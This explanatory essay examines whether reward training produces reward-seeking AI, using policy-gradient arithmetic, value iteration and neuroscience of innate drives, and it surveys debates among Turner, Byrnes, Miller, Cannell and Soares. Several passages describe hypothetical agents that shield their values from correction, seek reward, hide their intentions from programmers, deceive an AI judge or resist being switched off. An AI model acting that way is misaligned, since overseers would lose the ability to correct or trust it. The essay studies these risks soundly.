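The button's odds against juice start at 1:900. What happens to them depends on which action the policy takes.

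| Action taken | Reward minus baseline | Button's odds against juice afterwards | Button's probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Juice | 0.09 | 1:901 | 0.0999% |
| Idle | −0.91 | 1:977 | 0.0936% |
| Button | 9.09 | 1:160 | 0.51% |

The ten points make no difference until the policy presses the button. The baseline of 0.91 does include a tiny contribution from the button, which a learner that had never pressed it would have no data on. If the learner instead estimates the baseline from rewards it has received, the baseline never exceeds 1, and the button never becomes more likely relative to juice, however long training lasts. The rule doesn't search for reward and only adjusts the policy in response to what the policy has done.

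A single press, however, multiplies the button's odds relative to juice by about 5.6. The button's score rises by 0.1 × 9.09 × 0.999, or about 0.908, and juice's score falls by 0.1 × 9.09 × 0.9, or about 0.818, so the gap between them shrinks by 1.726. A second press straight afterwards would bring the odds to about 1:31, and after five in a row the policy would press the button more often than it took juice.

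Turner can fairly say that an agent learns nothing from a reward it never receives. He can also point out that the first update, averaged over actions according to their probability, slightly lowers the chance of pressing the button, from 0.1% to 0.0997%. This is because early updates mostly reinforce choosing juice over idling.

Turner's critics can fairly say that one accident in a thousand tries is common. If the probability stayed at 0.001, the policy would have a 37% chance of getting through a thousand tries without pressing the button, and less than one chance in twenty thousand of getting through ten thousand. Training by reward often involves far more than ten thousand tries. The policy could also learn to press the button every time without having any idea of reward, and Turner's definition of a reward optimizer doesn't require one. Even a policy made up of three numbers meets that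 definition if it reliably prefers the button to the juice.

In a real network, unlike in this example, actions share the same internal machinery, so an update to behaviour around juice can also change behaviour around the button. But the dependence on early behaviour also appears outside this example. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* describes "rich-get-richer" dynamics, in which the solution a model ends up with can depend heavily on the strategies it happens to try first.

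To prevent early accidents, Turner suggests keeping the button away from the AI until the AI can understand how pressing it would affect it, much as parents keep cocaine away from babies. This is sensible advice, but it makes the outcome depend partly on how well developers guard the button, not just on how reward works.

### Why a sensible agent doesn't try everything

Textbook theorems do guarantee that some learning methods end up with the policy that earns the most reward. One such method, value iteration, keeps a table with an estimated value V for every situation s and repeatedly updates each entry by the rule

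V(s) ← max over a of [r(s, a) + γV(s′)],

where s′ is the situation that action a leads to and γ is a discount on later rewards. Each round of updates passes value back by one step. Suppose a drug worth 1,000 points is 300 steps away and γ is 0.99. After about 300 rounds, the drug adds 1,000 × 0.99³⁰⁰, or roughly 49 points, to the value of setting out today. If everything available at home adds up to less than that, the agent sets out. Turner's own example is an agent that crosses the world for cocaine.

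The guarantee holds only if the method takes every situation and action into account. A learner that doesn't know in advance what its actions lead to has to try them all many times. In the real world, that would include walking off cliffs. Turner says no sane designer would build a general agent that explores like this, so the theorems don't apply to the agents people will build.

Byrnes's more specific reason is that an agent with any foresight can decide not to try cocaine, just as it can decide not to drop an anvil on its own head. It can predict that after a few doses it would care about cocaine and neglect what it cares about now, which is bad by its present values. So it never has the experience that would have changed what it cares about. Turner thinks this is why most people don't wirehead. The robot can likewise predict that if it comes to love the button, it will leave the rubbish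 on the floor.

This argument works for almost any goal, including bad ones, which is a drawback. Byrnes is glad that an agent might permanently avoid wireheading, but very unhappy that it might also protect its values from change before its programmers have got them right. He would also have made a weaker claim than Turner did, saying only that such an agent won't *necessarily* try to maximize reward.

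An agent that wants to keep its values could also try to get as much reward as possible. Imagine an agent that loves raspberries but gets more reward for blueberries. If training waits until the end of a long episode and then strengthens or weakens the whole policy according to its total reward, the agent should eat blueberries, score well and keep its love of raspberries. If each reward instead strengthens the particular thought that led to it, the agent should avoid blueberries in case it comes to love them. Byrnes compares the first kind of training to evolution and the second to learning within a lifetime. The choice between these comparisons therefore affects both how an agent's values form and whether a clever agent would seek reward to protect them.

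### Agents that predict their own reward

The problem that Turner's narrower claim set aside returns when an agent has foresight. Many planning agents choose the plan they predict will bring the most reward, so they seem to be reward optimizers by design.

Byrnes (2021), in *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*, argues that reward usually isn't something the agent desires. He considers agents that learn a model of the world and learn to predict reward from experience, but can't check what the reward function would return in a hypothetical situation. He imagines a simple-minded demon that edits an agent's desires. Whenever reward differs from what the agent expected, the demon makes whatever the agent is thinking about more or less desirable. The demon stands for the learning rule, which has no understanding of the world. The agent plans towards whatever the demon has made desirable,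 such as candy.

She may well learn about reward signals later, but by then it is often too late for the demon to make them attractive. Byrnes calls this "finders keepers". In the simplest version, a desire changes in proportion to the prediction error,

δ = reward received − reward expected.

Suppose a child has learned to expect 10 units of reward from candy. When candy brings those 10 units, δ is zero. When she later reads that certain signals in her brain also accompany candy, δ is still zero, so the idea of those signals gets no credit. Psychologists see the same effect in animals and call it blocking. Once a light reliably predicts food, an animal learns little about a bell that someone adds later. Timing also makes reward less likely to become an object of desire, since credit tends to go to whatever came slightly before the surprise.

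Byrnes doesn't think this always prevents a desire for reward. Sometimes the agent will be thinking about the reward signal when a surprise arrives, and the signal will get some of the credit. He distinguishes a weak drive to wirehead, where the agent wants more reward if nothing else is at stake, from a strong one, where the agent cares only about reward. He suspects that nearly all people have the weak drive and almost nobody has the strong one, though he warns that pleasure and the reward signal may not be the same thing.

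In an October 2024 forum debate about when reward is an agent's target, a participant who had researched dopamine, a brain chemical involved in learning from reward, argued that people do pursue reward but are bad at it. In his account, they picture a few vivid outcomes and roughly average how good each one feels, so a man considering a life of simulated bliss pictures his abandoned family and refuses. He argued that a better reasoner would add everything up properly and might accept, and so might a capable AI. Another participant answered that many very clever people turn down reward when it conflicts with what they care about.

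Better reasoning may not have this effect. A woman can be certain from neuroscience that the electrode would give her more reward than anything else in her life, and the part of her brain that makes plans attractive may still give it a low score, because that part learned from experiences like drinking juice and seeing friends. Her knowledge matters only if it affects the score. In an AI whose designers let the planner use the real reward code, such knowledge would affect the score, since the AI wouldn't have to rely on what it had learned to like. A lot therefore depends on whether engineers give the planner that access, and we can learn little about their choice from studying human brains.

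One participant cited AlphaZero, Google DeepMind's program for chess and Go, as an agent that already optimizes for reward. It does plan for reward in the sense that it searches through future positions for the moves most likely to win, and a win is worth one point. But it can only consider plans made up of legal moves, so it can't consider changing how wins are counted, which is the kind of plan that makes wireheading worrying.

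### Agents that learn how they are rewarded

A policy-gradient method can also produce a learner that tracks reward on its own. In the same debate, another critic described a choice between two levers, of which only the left one pays. A simple network with no memory learns to pull left. If someone swaps the levers after training, it keeps pulling left forever, as Turner would predict. The same method can also train a network that has a memory and can see its recent rewards, with the levers swapped often during training. Afterwards, with its weights frozen, this network will pull the wrong lever perhaps five times, get nothing, and switch.

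This shows that policy-gradient training can produce an agent that pursues reward. It is weaker evidence that such an agent would give up a task for reward, because the lever problem has no task apart from getting reward. Turner's test requires a situation where doing the task and getting the reward take different actions. Still, language models have a lot of memory within a conversation, and during training they often see the results of their own attempts, so they could learn this ability if it is useful.

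*Physics of RL*, a mathematical post from March 2026, tries to work out when it would be useful. In the model, an AI tackles each problem either by thinking about how the grader will judge it or by using a skill specific to that kind of problem. Let p be the probability that it thinks about the grader. The core of the model resembles an equation that biologists use for competing types in a population,

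dp/dt = k p(1 − p)(R₁ − R₂),

where R₁ is the average reward when the AI thinks about the grader, R₂ is the average reward when it doesn't, and k sets the speed. Both kinds of skill improve with practice, so an early gap between them can close before p gets large.

When training covers only one kind of problem, the specific skill often catches up and the AI never needs to think about the grader. With more kinds of problem, the AI can practise working out what the grader wants on all of them, but it practises a trick for sorting lists only on lists. More varied training therefore favours thinking about reward, and enough variety can make up for a very low starting probability of such thoughts. Turner had noted in 2022 that mazes and sonnets might both strengthen thoughts about reward.

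The result assumes that thinking about the grader helps on average and carries over to new problems at least as well as specific skills do. Nobody has shown that the model fits a real training run. One reader pointed out that thinking about the grader may not help without the specific skill, in which case it could be easier just to improve the skill. Arithmetic also carries over to many kinds of problem, and it isn't a form of reward-seeking.

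In December 2025, Turner withdrew one of his arguments because of language models. He had reasoned that an agent's main goal has to form early in reward training, before the agent has learned about reward, just as people come to value their friends long before they hear about dopamine. But language models learn about reward in pretraining. Their pretraining data also includes many stories in which clever AIs chase reward, and Turner worries that a model might come to see itself as one of those AIs and act accordingly. He also now thinks someone could fairly easily make a language model put reward first, perhaps just by telling it to.

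Turner still predicts that ordinary training by reward won't produce a reward optimizer by itself. To prove him wrong, someone would have to publish a system that, when it could either complete the task or get more reward, chose the reward more than 70% of the time across varied tasks. The system would also have to try to influence the reward signal itself. Finding an unintended way to complete the task wouldn't count, and neither would a system whose trainers had told it to maximize reward. Olli Järviniemi, who reviewed Turner's essay favourably, agrees that reward isn't by definition an agent's goal. But he thinks some forms of reward-seeking are very likely, and he doesn't know how deep or strategic they will become.

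Even if Turner's prediction holds, an AI can go badly wrong without caring about reward. In a comment on *Physics of RL*, Byrnes imagines an AI health coach whose reward depends on its user's heart rate, sleep and daily steps. It might come to care about those measurements themselves, force the user to exercise for the rest of his life, and stop anyone from switching it off. The coach doesn't want to tamper with its reward signal. Like the juice drinker, it values what it was rewarded for, but its makers chose the wrong things to reward.

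## The case that innate circuits do much of the work

The health coach's makers chose what to reward, but a child's reward circuits develop from her genes. Byrnes thinks these circuits are a large part of why most people grow up caring about one another. He agrees with Pope that learning within a lifetime is the right comparison, at least for the kind of AI he expects. But he concludes that if kindness depends on particular innate drives, an AI that learns as people do will be kind only if someone puts similar drives into its reward function, and nobody yet knows how to write them.

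### A part that learns and a part that steers

*[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 3. Two subsystems*, a chapter Byrnes last revised in January 2026, divides the brain according to how each part gets its abilities. The larger part "learns from scratch". Its connections start out more or less random, so it produces nothing more useful than twitches until it learns from experience. By his estimate it takes up more than 90% of the brain's volume and includes the cortex, the hippocampus, the amygdala, the cerebellum and the striatum.

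The rest of the brain, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, follows rules set by genes. Byrnes compares it to the dull part of a company's tax software, which attaches one form for customers in Texas and another for accounts above half a million dollars. When the body runs short of food, for example, these circuits make a person hungry, start rewarding her for getting food, and lower her fertility. Some of the rules bypass learning altogether. A mouse runs from a dark shape that expands overhead, which usually means a bird. If it had to learn this by trial and error, its first mistake would usually kill it.

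Byrnes calls this smaller part the steering subsystem because it also sends rewards and other training signals to the part that learns. The cortex learns in roughly similar ways in squirrels and humans. He thinks squirrels end up burying nuts and humans end up worrying about status mainly because their brainstems reward different things, just as one learning program can master either chess or Go depending on what its programmers reward.

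The part of the brain that mostly learns makes up 87% of its volume in humans, 79% in chimpanzees, 51% in chickens and 22% in frogs. Byrnes takes this as a sign that flexible intelligence needs a lot of learning machinery. But a region's size is a poor guide to how much it influences values. A chess program's reward function can be a single line that gives a point for checkmate. If a programmer changes that line to reward losing, the same huge network will learn to lose.

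### Can genes refer to death?

Genes can connect a circuit to the eye because the nerve fibres leaving the retina are in much the same place in everyone. It is harder to see how they could connect a circuit to an idea. Turner (2022), in *Human values and biases are inaccessible to the genome*, imagines engineers who want an AI to care about trees. They could plan to count the trees represented inside the trained network, but before training nobody knows which of its numbers will represent a tree.

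Turner thinks the same obstacle applies to the concept of death. Children form the concept in brain cells that differ from person to person, so genes can't specify a circuit that activates exactly when someone thinks about death and then frightens him. The same goes for thoughts about his family, about cheating on his partner, or about a colleague's higher status. Like Pope, Turner concludes that genes work indirectly, through simple rewards for what the senses register and through the way the brain learns.

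If the concept of a person formed in a predictable position, say a fixed distance from the areas that detect edges and shapes, genes could get around the obstacle by placing a circuit there. Turner answers that the cortex develops very differently in people who are blind from birth, so the circuit would be in the wrong place, yet blind people care about others. Either the circuit isn't what makes people care, or it doesn't exist. This is a good argument against locating concepts by position, but it doesn't exclude circuits that start from several senses, since a blind baby still hears voices and feels someone holding her.

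Turner first put the chance that genes can reach several such mental events at under 4%. He raised it to 8% after talking to the AI researcher Richard Ngo, then lowered it to 3%, partly because of an old argument about whether pecking is innate in chicks. The ethologist Konrad Lorenz had said it was, but other researchers traced it to movements the chick makes inside the egg.

Jacob Cannell, who runs a startup and writes about neuroscience and AI, thinks evolution did solve the problem. Byrnes describes the solution Cannell proposes in *My take on Jacob Cannell's take on AGI safety* (2022). A simple innate circuit responds to roughly the right things early in life, and because it is active at the same time as the learned concept, the brain can connect the two. Imprinting is the standard example. A newly hatched chick follows any large thing that moves nearby, which is nearly always its mother.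 As the chick learns what its mother looks like, its attachment moves to that more detailed picture. If a person or a glider appears at the right time instead, the chick will follow that.

Turner replied that imprinting starts from something the chick can see, so it isn't a case of genes linking behavior to a concept the genome can't directly specify. That's true of the starting cue, but the chick ends up attached to a learned representation of one particular bird, which genes could not have specified in advance.

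Another critic pointed out that animals had circuits for regulating hunger and fear long before they had a cortex. The cortex learns to predict the signals these circuits produce in the body, which is why just thinking about an armed stranger can make someone's heart race. Turner accepted that he should have discussed these older circuits, but he still asked for evidence that they give genes access to abstract ideas. He got examples and theories but no experiment.

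Everyone in this exchange accepts that genes can respond to sights, sounds and bodily states, and that learning accounts for the rest. They disagree about how precisely these crude cues can direct what a person comes to care about.

### From tickling to jokes

Byrnes thinks innate circuits can direct learning quite precisely. His answer to Turner adds a set of predictors he calls Thought Assessors. They belong to the part of the brain that learns, and each learns to predict a particular innate reaction, such as crying, getting goosebumps or fleeing. Adam Marblestone, whose essay in Asterisk explains the idea, says there could be hundreds or thousands.

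Laughter is one of the better-developed examples. Many biologists think it evolved as a signal that a fight is only play. According to Byrnes, a circuit in the hypothalamus triggers laughter when there are mild signs of danger and no serious ones, as when a parent tickles a baby. Researchers have found circuits of this sort in rats by tickling them.

Now suppose an uncle often tickles the baby. She has already learned to recognise him, so some group of neurons in her cortex becomes active when he appears. The laughter predictor receives signals from these neurons and from thousands of others. In the simplest textbook version, it adds up its inputs to get a prediction,

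p = Σ wᵢxᵢ,

where xᵢ is 1 if group i is active and 0 if not, and wᵢ is the strength of that group's connection. It then adjusts each connection by

Δwᵢ = η(y − p)xᵢ,

where y is 1 if the innate circuit triggered laughter and 0 if it didn't, and η sets the speed of learning. If η is 0.2, the uncle's connection starts at zero and nothing else matters, ten ticklings bring it to 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 0.89. Neurons for the sofa are active during tickling too, but they are also active on many quiet afternoons, and each of those weakens their connection.

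After that, the baby starts to giggle when her uncle walks in. No gene had to specify which neurons would represent him, because the learning rule found them. As she gets older, the same predictor can detect subtler mixtures of threat and safety, such as peekaboo, a friend's teasing, or a joke about a subject that makes everyone slightly nervous.

The simple rule has a problem with jokes. Nobody is tickling her when she hears one, so if the innate circuit responds only to touch, y is 0 and each joke weakens the connection. To avoid this, the innate circuit has to take the prediction into account, and Marblestone does say that innate circuits can use such predictions when they compute rewards. But then something has to stop a mistaken prediction from confirming itself, and much of the remaining work is figuring out how.

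More serious social feelings are harder to explain. A scientist who makes a mistake in front of someone she admires feels ashamed, though nothing in her brainstem could represent "scientist". In his May 2026 preprint, *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, Byrnes tries to explain how such reactions, including the reaction to an insult, could arise. His explanation combines crude visual detectors in the brainstem, learning in the amygdala, and signals that capture a person's attention and change how fast she learns. He calls the theory a sketch, and Marblestone, who is sympathetic, considers its details far from validated.

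Byrnes agrees with Turner that no gene refers directly to an insult. But he thinks innate drives can still be numerous and quite specific, because the predictors let simple circuits shape reactions to things no ancestor ever met.

### Cells, newborns and climbing shapes

Counts of brain cell types give some support to the division. In recent surveys of the whole mouse brain, researchers measured which genes were active in millions of individual cells and sorted the cells into thousands of types. Chen and Macosko (2026), in *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain*, a review that has not been peer-reviewed, report that deep regions such as the hypothalamus and brainstem have the greatest variety. Many neuroscientists had expected the cortex to be the most varied region, but its different areas mostly share the same types.

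They describe the pattern with a power law, T = cNᵇ, where T is the number of cell types, N is the number of neurons and c is a constant. The exponent b is below 1 in the learning regions and above 1 in the steering regions. For example, with made-up exponents, a region with ten times as many neurons has about 1.6 times as many cell types if b is 0.2, and about 16 times as many if b is 1.2. One would expect this pattern if evolution enlarged the cortex by copying a general-purpose unit and enlarged the brainstem by adding new specialised circuits.

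The counts fit Byrnes's division well, but they don't show that social drives are complex. Swallowing alone requires the brainstem to coordinate dozens of muscles and check that the animal isn't breathing in. Much of the variety could serve jobs like that. Chen and Macosko also interpret the counts using Byrnes's division, so their interpretation isn't independent support for it.

Stimulation experiments provide more direct evidence. In rodents, researchers have activated particular groups of cells in these regions and produced thirst, itching, nausea and something like the experience of isolation. Marblestone also cites work from Catherine Dulac's lab at Harvard, which identified neurons in the mouse hypothalamus that make isolation unpleasant and drive the animal to seek company. A few human patients have felt despair, shame or extreme generosity when doctors stimulated the midbrain or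 hypothalamus. These are single cases, and the current may have affected other regions, but they make it harder to believe that the innate part handles only food and pain.

If some social drives are innate, they might be visible in babies who haven't yet learned much. Babies do seem to be born with a bias towards faces. Goren, Sarty and Wu reported in 1975 that 40 newborns, half of them under about nine minutes old, turned their heads and eyes further to follow a drawing of a face than a scrambled one. Johnson, Morton and colleagues repeated the result in 1991 and found that this tendency declined in the second month. They suggested that a crude early mechanism turns the baby towards faces while the cortex learns about them, and that the cortex then takes over.

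Byrnes's theory requires this kind of arrangement. The innate detector also appears to be very crude. Byrnes notes evidence that it responds to three dark blobs in a rough triangle, and to faces only incidentally. But someone can pay close attention to a face without caring about the person, as a con artist does.

The evidence that babies prefer kind behaviour is much weaker than it once looked. In 2007 Hamlin, Wynn and Bloom showed infants a wooden shape with eyes that kept failing to climb a hill. One character pushed it up and another pushed it down. The infants could then reach for one of the two characters, and 14 of 16 ten-month-olds and all 12 six-month-olds chose the helper. ManyBabies, an international network of infant laboratories, later repeated the study in 37 laboratories. The final analysis included 567 infants aged between five and a half and ten and a half months. Among those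 who saw the climber, about 49% chose the helper, which is no better than chance.

Byrnes's position doesn't depend on the original result. He expects innate drives to mature at different ages, as the sex drive does at puberty, and the predictors in his model need time to learn. But if a drive may appear at any age and only after learning, it is hard to say which observation of children would count against his position.

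### Inherited differences in values

Twins offer a different kind of evidence. Identical twins share all their DNA, while fraternal twins share on average half of the DNA that varies between people. If identical twins resemble each other more, researchers attribute the extra resemblance to genes. The simplest estimate of heritability is

h² = 2(r_I − r_F),

where r_I and r_F are the correlations between identical and between fraternal twins. For example, if identical twins correlate at 0.40 in some attitude and fraternal twins at 0.20, heritability is 0.40. The method assumes that identical twins don't also get more similar treatment in ways that affect the attitude.

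Geoffrey Miller's *The heritability of human values* (2022) uses heritability studies to criticise shard theory, which Miller, an evolutionary psychologist, thinks comes too close to treating the mind as a blank slate. He cites a 2015 analysis of 17,804 traits, drawn from 2,748 papers and more than 14 million pairs of twins, in which average heritability was 0.49. In another analysis, of 134 studies, the heritability of personality traits was about 0.40. Political values are similarly heritable. Religious belief, a sense of justice and even vegetarianism are also heritable to some degree, and growing up in the same home often makes surprisingly little difference.

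Miller also argues that if genes only set up some simple rewards before birth, their influence should fade as experience accumulates. For many traits, their influence grows instead. Heritability estimates for intelligence rise from about 20% in infancy to about 80% in adulthood, and helpful behaviour becomes more heritable between the ages of two and seven.

Byrnes's reply was that this is what one should expect if people inherit different reward functions. He imagines a girl named Alice whose innate rewards make her receptive to authoritarian politics. In a sheltered childhood she never hears a case for it, so she isn't an authoritarian child. As an adult she meets more people and reads more books, and she is likely to find the arguments that appeal to her. (He admits that he has no idea what kind of reward function would do this.)

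The shard theorists replied that their claim is about how genes affect values, not how much, and Pope rejects the blank slate. Miller had objected that genes build hearts and lungs without scanning a finished one, so they shouldn't have to scan a brain to build a fear of death. But genes direct where heart cells grow, while learning determines where in the brain a concept forms. Miller's comparison supports the idea that evolution can produce complicated results, but it doesn't explain how evolution could produce a fear of death.

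Miller had also cited brain scans as evidence that the wiring of the cortex is heritable. Byrnes answered that this is compatible with a cortex that starts out random only locally. Similarly, an engineer decides which layers of an artificial network connect to which, but the network still has to learn about dogs from scratch.

Part of the confusion comes from the word "heritable", which sounds like "hard-wired". As in the breeders' formula, heritability is only the share of variation within a population that comes from genetic differences. The number of legs people have has a heritability close to zero, even though genes build legs, because nearly everyone has genes for two and most of the variation comes from accidents and surgery. Voting is moderately heritable, although it didn't exist when humans evolved. Genes could affect it through energy, sociability or interest in arguments.

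Heritability also depends on the environment. Suppose genetic differences contribute 4 units of variance to some attitude and differences in experience contribute 6. Heritability is then 0.40. If schools and the media make everyone's experience more alike, so that it contributes only 1 unit, heritability rises to 0.80, though nobody's genes have changed. Most twin studies compare people within one country, so they can't measure the effect of influences that everyone there shares. For example, if a whole nation gave up duelling, the heritability of aggressiveness could stay the same.

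Twin studies show that genes have a considerable influence on a person's values, which is evidence against the view that upbringing explains nearly everything. They can't show whether genes act on specific drives, as Byrnes believes, or on general settings such as curiosity or how quickly parts of the brain mature. If most of the effect comes through general settings, the twin results are little help in writing a reward function for kindness.

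### Intelligence without the usual sympathies

One way to test whether kindness needs its own drives is to look at people who learn normally but lack them. Byrnes thinks "high-functioning sociopaths" come close. He has known two or so very well, and says they understood language, science and other people, and carried out elaborate plans. They could say what was honourable or fair, but this didn't motivate them. He infers that intelligence doesn't require social drives, and that knowing what is right doesn't make a person want to do it.

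Psychologists study such people as psychopaths, and some of their findings fit this account. In 2005, Viding, Blair and colleagues reported on about 3,700 pairs of seven-year-old twins whose teachers had rated them for traits such as lack of guilt and lack of concern for others. Genes accounted for about two-thirds of the difference between the most callous children and the average. Callousness is therefore partly genetic and visible by age seven. But high heritability doesn't show what the genes affect, and an unusual drive is only one possibility.

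Other results fit less well. In an experiment that Newman and Kosson published in 1986, prisoners had to learn by trial and error which numbers to respond to and which to ignore. When the task offered both rewards and penalties, those with psychopathy responded more often than other prisoners to numbers that cost them money. When it involved only penalties, they did as well as the others. So they may differ in how they learn or direct their attention, as well as in what they find rewarding. Prison is also a poor place to look for the people Byrnes has in mind, because successful ones are less likely to be there.

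In 2013, Meffert and colleagues scanned 18 offenders with psychopathy while they watched films of hands that caressed or hurt each other. Brain areas that usually respond to other people's feelings responded less than in the comparison group. When the researchers asked the offenders to try to feel what the people in the films felt, most of the difference disappeared. This suggests that the offenders can represent other people's feelings but don't usually do so. The cause might be a missing drive, but it might equally be a learned habit of attention.

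Byrnes also mentions a patient known as SM, who has no working amygdala and feels little social fear but has general intelligence. The case supports his view that intelligence doesn't require the usual feelings. It is weaker support for his view of where those feelings come from, because he places the amygdala in the part of the brain that learns.

Psychopathy shows fairly clearly that a person can understand other people without caring much about them. It is only suggestive evidence that the cause is a difference in innate reward circuitry with otherwise ordinary learning. Byrnes's forecast about AI depends mostly on the first claim, which is better supported. If developers can build a highly capable AI without social drives, they have no commercial need to work out how those drives function. They will probably need to include some form of curiosity, and perhaps something that draws attention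 to human speech. Beyond that, he expects them to reward whatever they want done, such as increasing a bank balance, which no animal has ever had an innate drive to do.

### Five drives or thirty

How hard it would be to copy human social drives depends partly on how many there are. Byrnes and Cannell disagree about the number, though they largely agree about how innate circuits could connect with learned concepts. *My take on Jacob Cannell's take on AGI safety* includes Cannell's replies, and one of their longest arguments is about pictures of landscapes.

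In many countries people like scenes with water, scattered trees and a path that curves out of sight. Some evolutionary psychologists say this is because such places were good for early humans to live in. Cannell thinks a general appetite for information explains the preference, since a view of a river changes with the light and the weather and suggests places to explore. Byrnes answers that someone who has looked at the same river for three years learns almost nothing from it. He suspects that the brainstem responds to some simple visual pattern that good habitats happen to contain. An animal in a bad habitat may die before it learns to leave, so a small innate reward for the right surroundings would be useful. Neither man could say which pictures his theory predicts people will buy, so they did not settle the disagreement.

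Cannell and Byrnes have a similar disagreement about where the desire for status comes from. Cannell thinks much of what people want follows from a general drive for what he calls empowerment, which means having many options open. In his view, a baby learns to control her arms because control is rewarding. The same drive leads her to try to influence her parents' beliefs, since those also affect what happens to her, and a desire for status follows. Byrnes strongly believes that people have an innate drive for status. He adds that a baby can't calculate which actions will give her the most options later, and that adults often don't either. People may leave a man alone because he has a reputation for revenge, but working this out usually isn't what made him vengeful.

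Byrnes expects human social instincts to consist of about thirty separate reactions, and he guesses that Cannell would expect about five. Neither number comes from a measurement. Their views are closer than these numbers suggest, since Cannell accepts that describing the whole human reward function might take thousands of lines written like a computer program.

The genome has plenty of room for a list of five social drives or thirty, so we can't use its size to decide between them. Each letter holds at most two bits, which comes to about 750 megabytes for the whole genome, and five thousand lines of fifty characters would take only a quarter of a megabyte. A separate instruction for every connection in the brain, even at one bit each, would take more than 16,000 times the genome's capacity. This is a good reason to think that learning fills in most of the detail, though not a complete one,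 because a short program can produce a long and regular pattern. The size of the genome is therefore evidence against an innate list of everything an adult likes.

The number of drives matters because a short list would be easier to discover and test. Cannell wants to build versions of these drives into simulated agents, see how they turn out, and improve them. He expects most of the complexity to lie in sexual attraction and in the instincts that support altruism. If Byrnes is right, there are more drives to find, and it would be easier to miss one. For example, an AI with a drive for loyalty but no sense of fairness might treat everyone except its owner terribly.

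### Agents that learn mostly from experience

In *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (April 2025), Byrnes applied this reasoning to a proposal by David Silver and Richard Sutton, two pioneers of reinforcement learning. Silver and Sutton had predicted that future AI agents would learn mainly from the results of their own actions instead of from human text. They suggested that a neural network should compute the reward by combining measurable signals to suit the user's goal, which might include exam results for someone learning Spanish. Users would also report how satisfied they were, and developers would use these reports to adjust the reward.

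The health coach at the end of the last section is an agent of this kind. Byrnes points out that it could also attach the user's step counter to a paint shaker. If a weak agent does this, developers can switch it off, change the reward and try again. He thinks this works only until an agent plans well enough to expect the correction. Just as a person who thinks the cafeteria may be closed packs a lunch, a capable agent that expects its programmers to intervene could plan around that, for example by hiding its intentions.

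Byrnes thinks that an agent without innate social drives wouldn't pick up human decency just by living among people. He gives the example of a man named Ahmed standing in a queue. Someone who watches Ahmed learns that people who stand there get ice cream after a few minutes, which gives her a reason to join him if she likes ice cream. Most people would also feel a slight pull to do as Ahmed does, especially if they admire him. In Byrnes's view, this extra pull comes from innate social drives, and an agent without them would learn only the facts. Knowing more about Ahmed's feelings wouldn't change this, since hunters also predict what an animal will think and feel, and they use those predictions to kill it.

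Byrnes concludes that an agent trained in this way would cooperate when cooperation served its goals and betray people when it didn't. He thinks more than 95% of humans are different because their reward circuitry makes other people's welfare and approval matter to them directly. Today's language models also differ from such an agent, because they get their habits from human text, so he accepts a chatbot's friendliness as some real evidence that it isn't secretly callous. People, by contrast, imitate others only when they want to. A teenager may take up skateboarding because a friend does it, and give it up when someone he despises starts.

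This is a strong argument against assuming that a capable agent will become kind just by watching kind people. Byrnes is also nearly certain that such an agent would be callous unless someone invents a better reward function, which is harder to justify. The human evidence shows at most how people come to care about each other, and an AI might come to care about people in some other way. Developers may also start with a language model and then train it by experience, and the result would depend on how much of what the model learned from human writing survives the later training.

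They could also have a language model judge the agent's behaviour against written instructions to be kind. In *Foom & Doom 2*, a June 2025 essay, Byrnes stresses that the reward functions of the agents he expects will consist of code, not natural language, and doubts that using AIs to supervise other AIs will help much. A language model judge partly blurs the line between code and language, but the agent would then be rewarded for convincing the judge, which a good liar can do without being kind. The host of a later interview had been struck by how capable and friendly Anthropic's coding assistant had become, but Byrnes still expected superintelligent AI to be ruthless because he expects it to be a different kind of system.

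Marblestone wants to find out what the human drives are. Since 2016 he has argued that evolution gave the brain many specialised training signals, which teach different parts of the cortex different things. He thinks AI researchers have largely mastered network design and learning rules but have neglected the question of what to train on. He thinks neuroscience could help most with that question. He proposes large projects to map the brain and new research groups to study how its innate part trains the rest.

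Marblestone expects this to take more than a few years even with that effort. Byrnes guesses that superintelligent AI with a brain-like design will arrive in 5 to 25 years, though he says it could be sooner or later, so the maps may not be ready in time. If they are, they will describe drives that evolved in helpless infants who spend years with the people who raise them. Developers will still have to find out whether the same drives produce kindness in a machine that develops differently.

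## Other ways to match AI training with biology

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think machines differ from children in ways that remove most of the hope people draw from human upbringing. Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded. Their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* uses evolution as its main example of how training goes wrong. Other critics of the lifetime comparison say a lifetime corresponds to a single chatbot conversation, or that training is most like breeding dogs.

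### Drives that happened to fit

Many different drives can produce the same good behaviour in training, and training doesn't distinguish between them. Soares explained the problem in *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?*, an October 2025 episode of the podcast Clearer Thinking. In his example, someone watching early humans considers two theories. One is that humans want to reproduce, and the other is that they want things like food and sex, and will invent contraception when they can. Both theories predict that cleverer humans will leave more children, so the observer can't use that outcome to decide which is right. Soares thinks a chatbot's everyday helpfulness is equally uninformative about its drives.

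Soares pays more attention to odd cases. An early human gorging on honeycomb would have been a hint of how humans would later eat. Similarly, when asked, chatbots say that a person showing signs of psychosis should get some sleep, yet some have encouraged such a person's delusions. Soares infers that training gives models shallow drives towards things that were only correlated with its targets.

*The Standard Analogy*, a dialogue between a fictional optimist and pessimist, has a good reply. The optimist says that aliens watching early humans could have predicted that their descendants would care about sex, sugar and fun. The pessimist agrees, but thinks the same aliens would predict that chatbots will care about things humans have no words for. Soares's point holds for any two theories that predict the same behaviour. But the more varied the tests, the fewer other drives will produce the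 same behaviour as the intended one in all of them, so good behaviour across many unusual situations is some evidence that an AI has the intended drive.

In *Human Values Are Contingent*, part of their book's online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares guess that sympathy arose from early humans' need to predict one another. Each person already had a brain much like everyone else's, so evolution could reuse it to imagine being someone else. The imagined feelings leak into real ones, which is why people wince when a rock lands on another person's toe. An AI doesn't have a human body or start with a humanlike brain, so it has to learn about people from the outside.

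For this reason Yudkowsky and Soares reject the idea of raising an AI like a child. Culture shaped human values by acting on human brains, and another species would have reacted differently to the same events. They suspect that even humans needed some luck, since belief in the equality of souls before God played a large part in ending slavery. Byrnes thinks an AI would need the right innate rewards. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, it might also need a humanlike way of understanding other people, which a reward function wouldn't supply.

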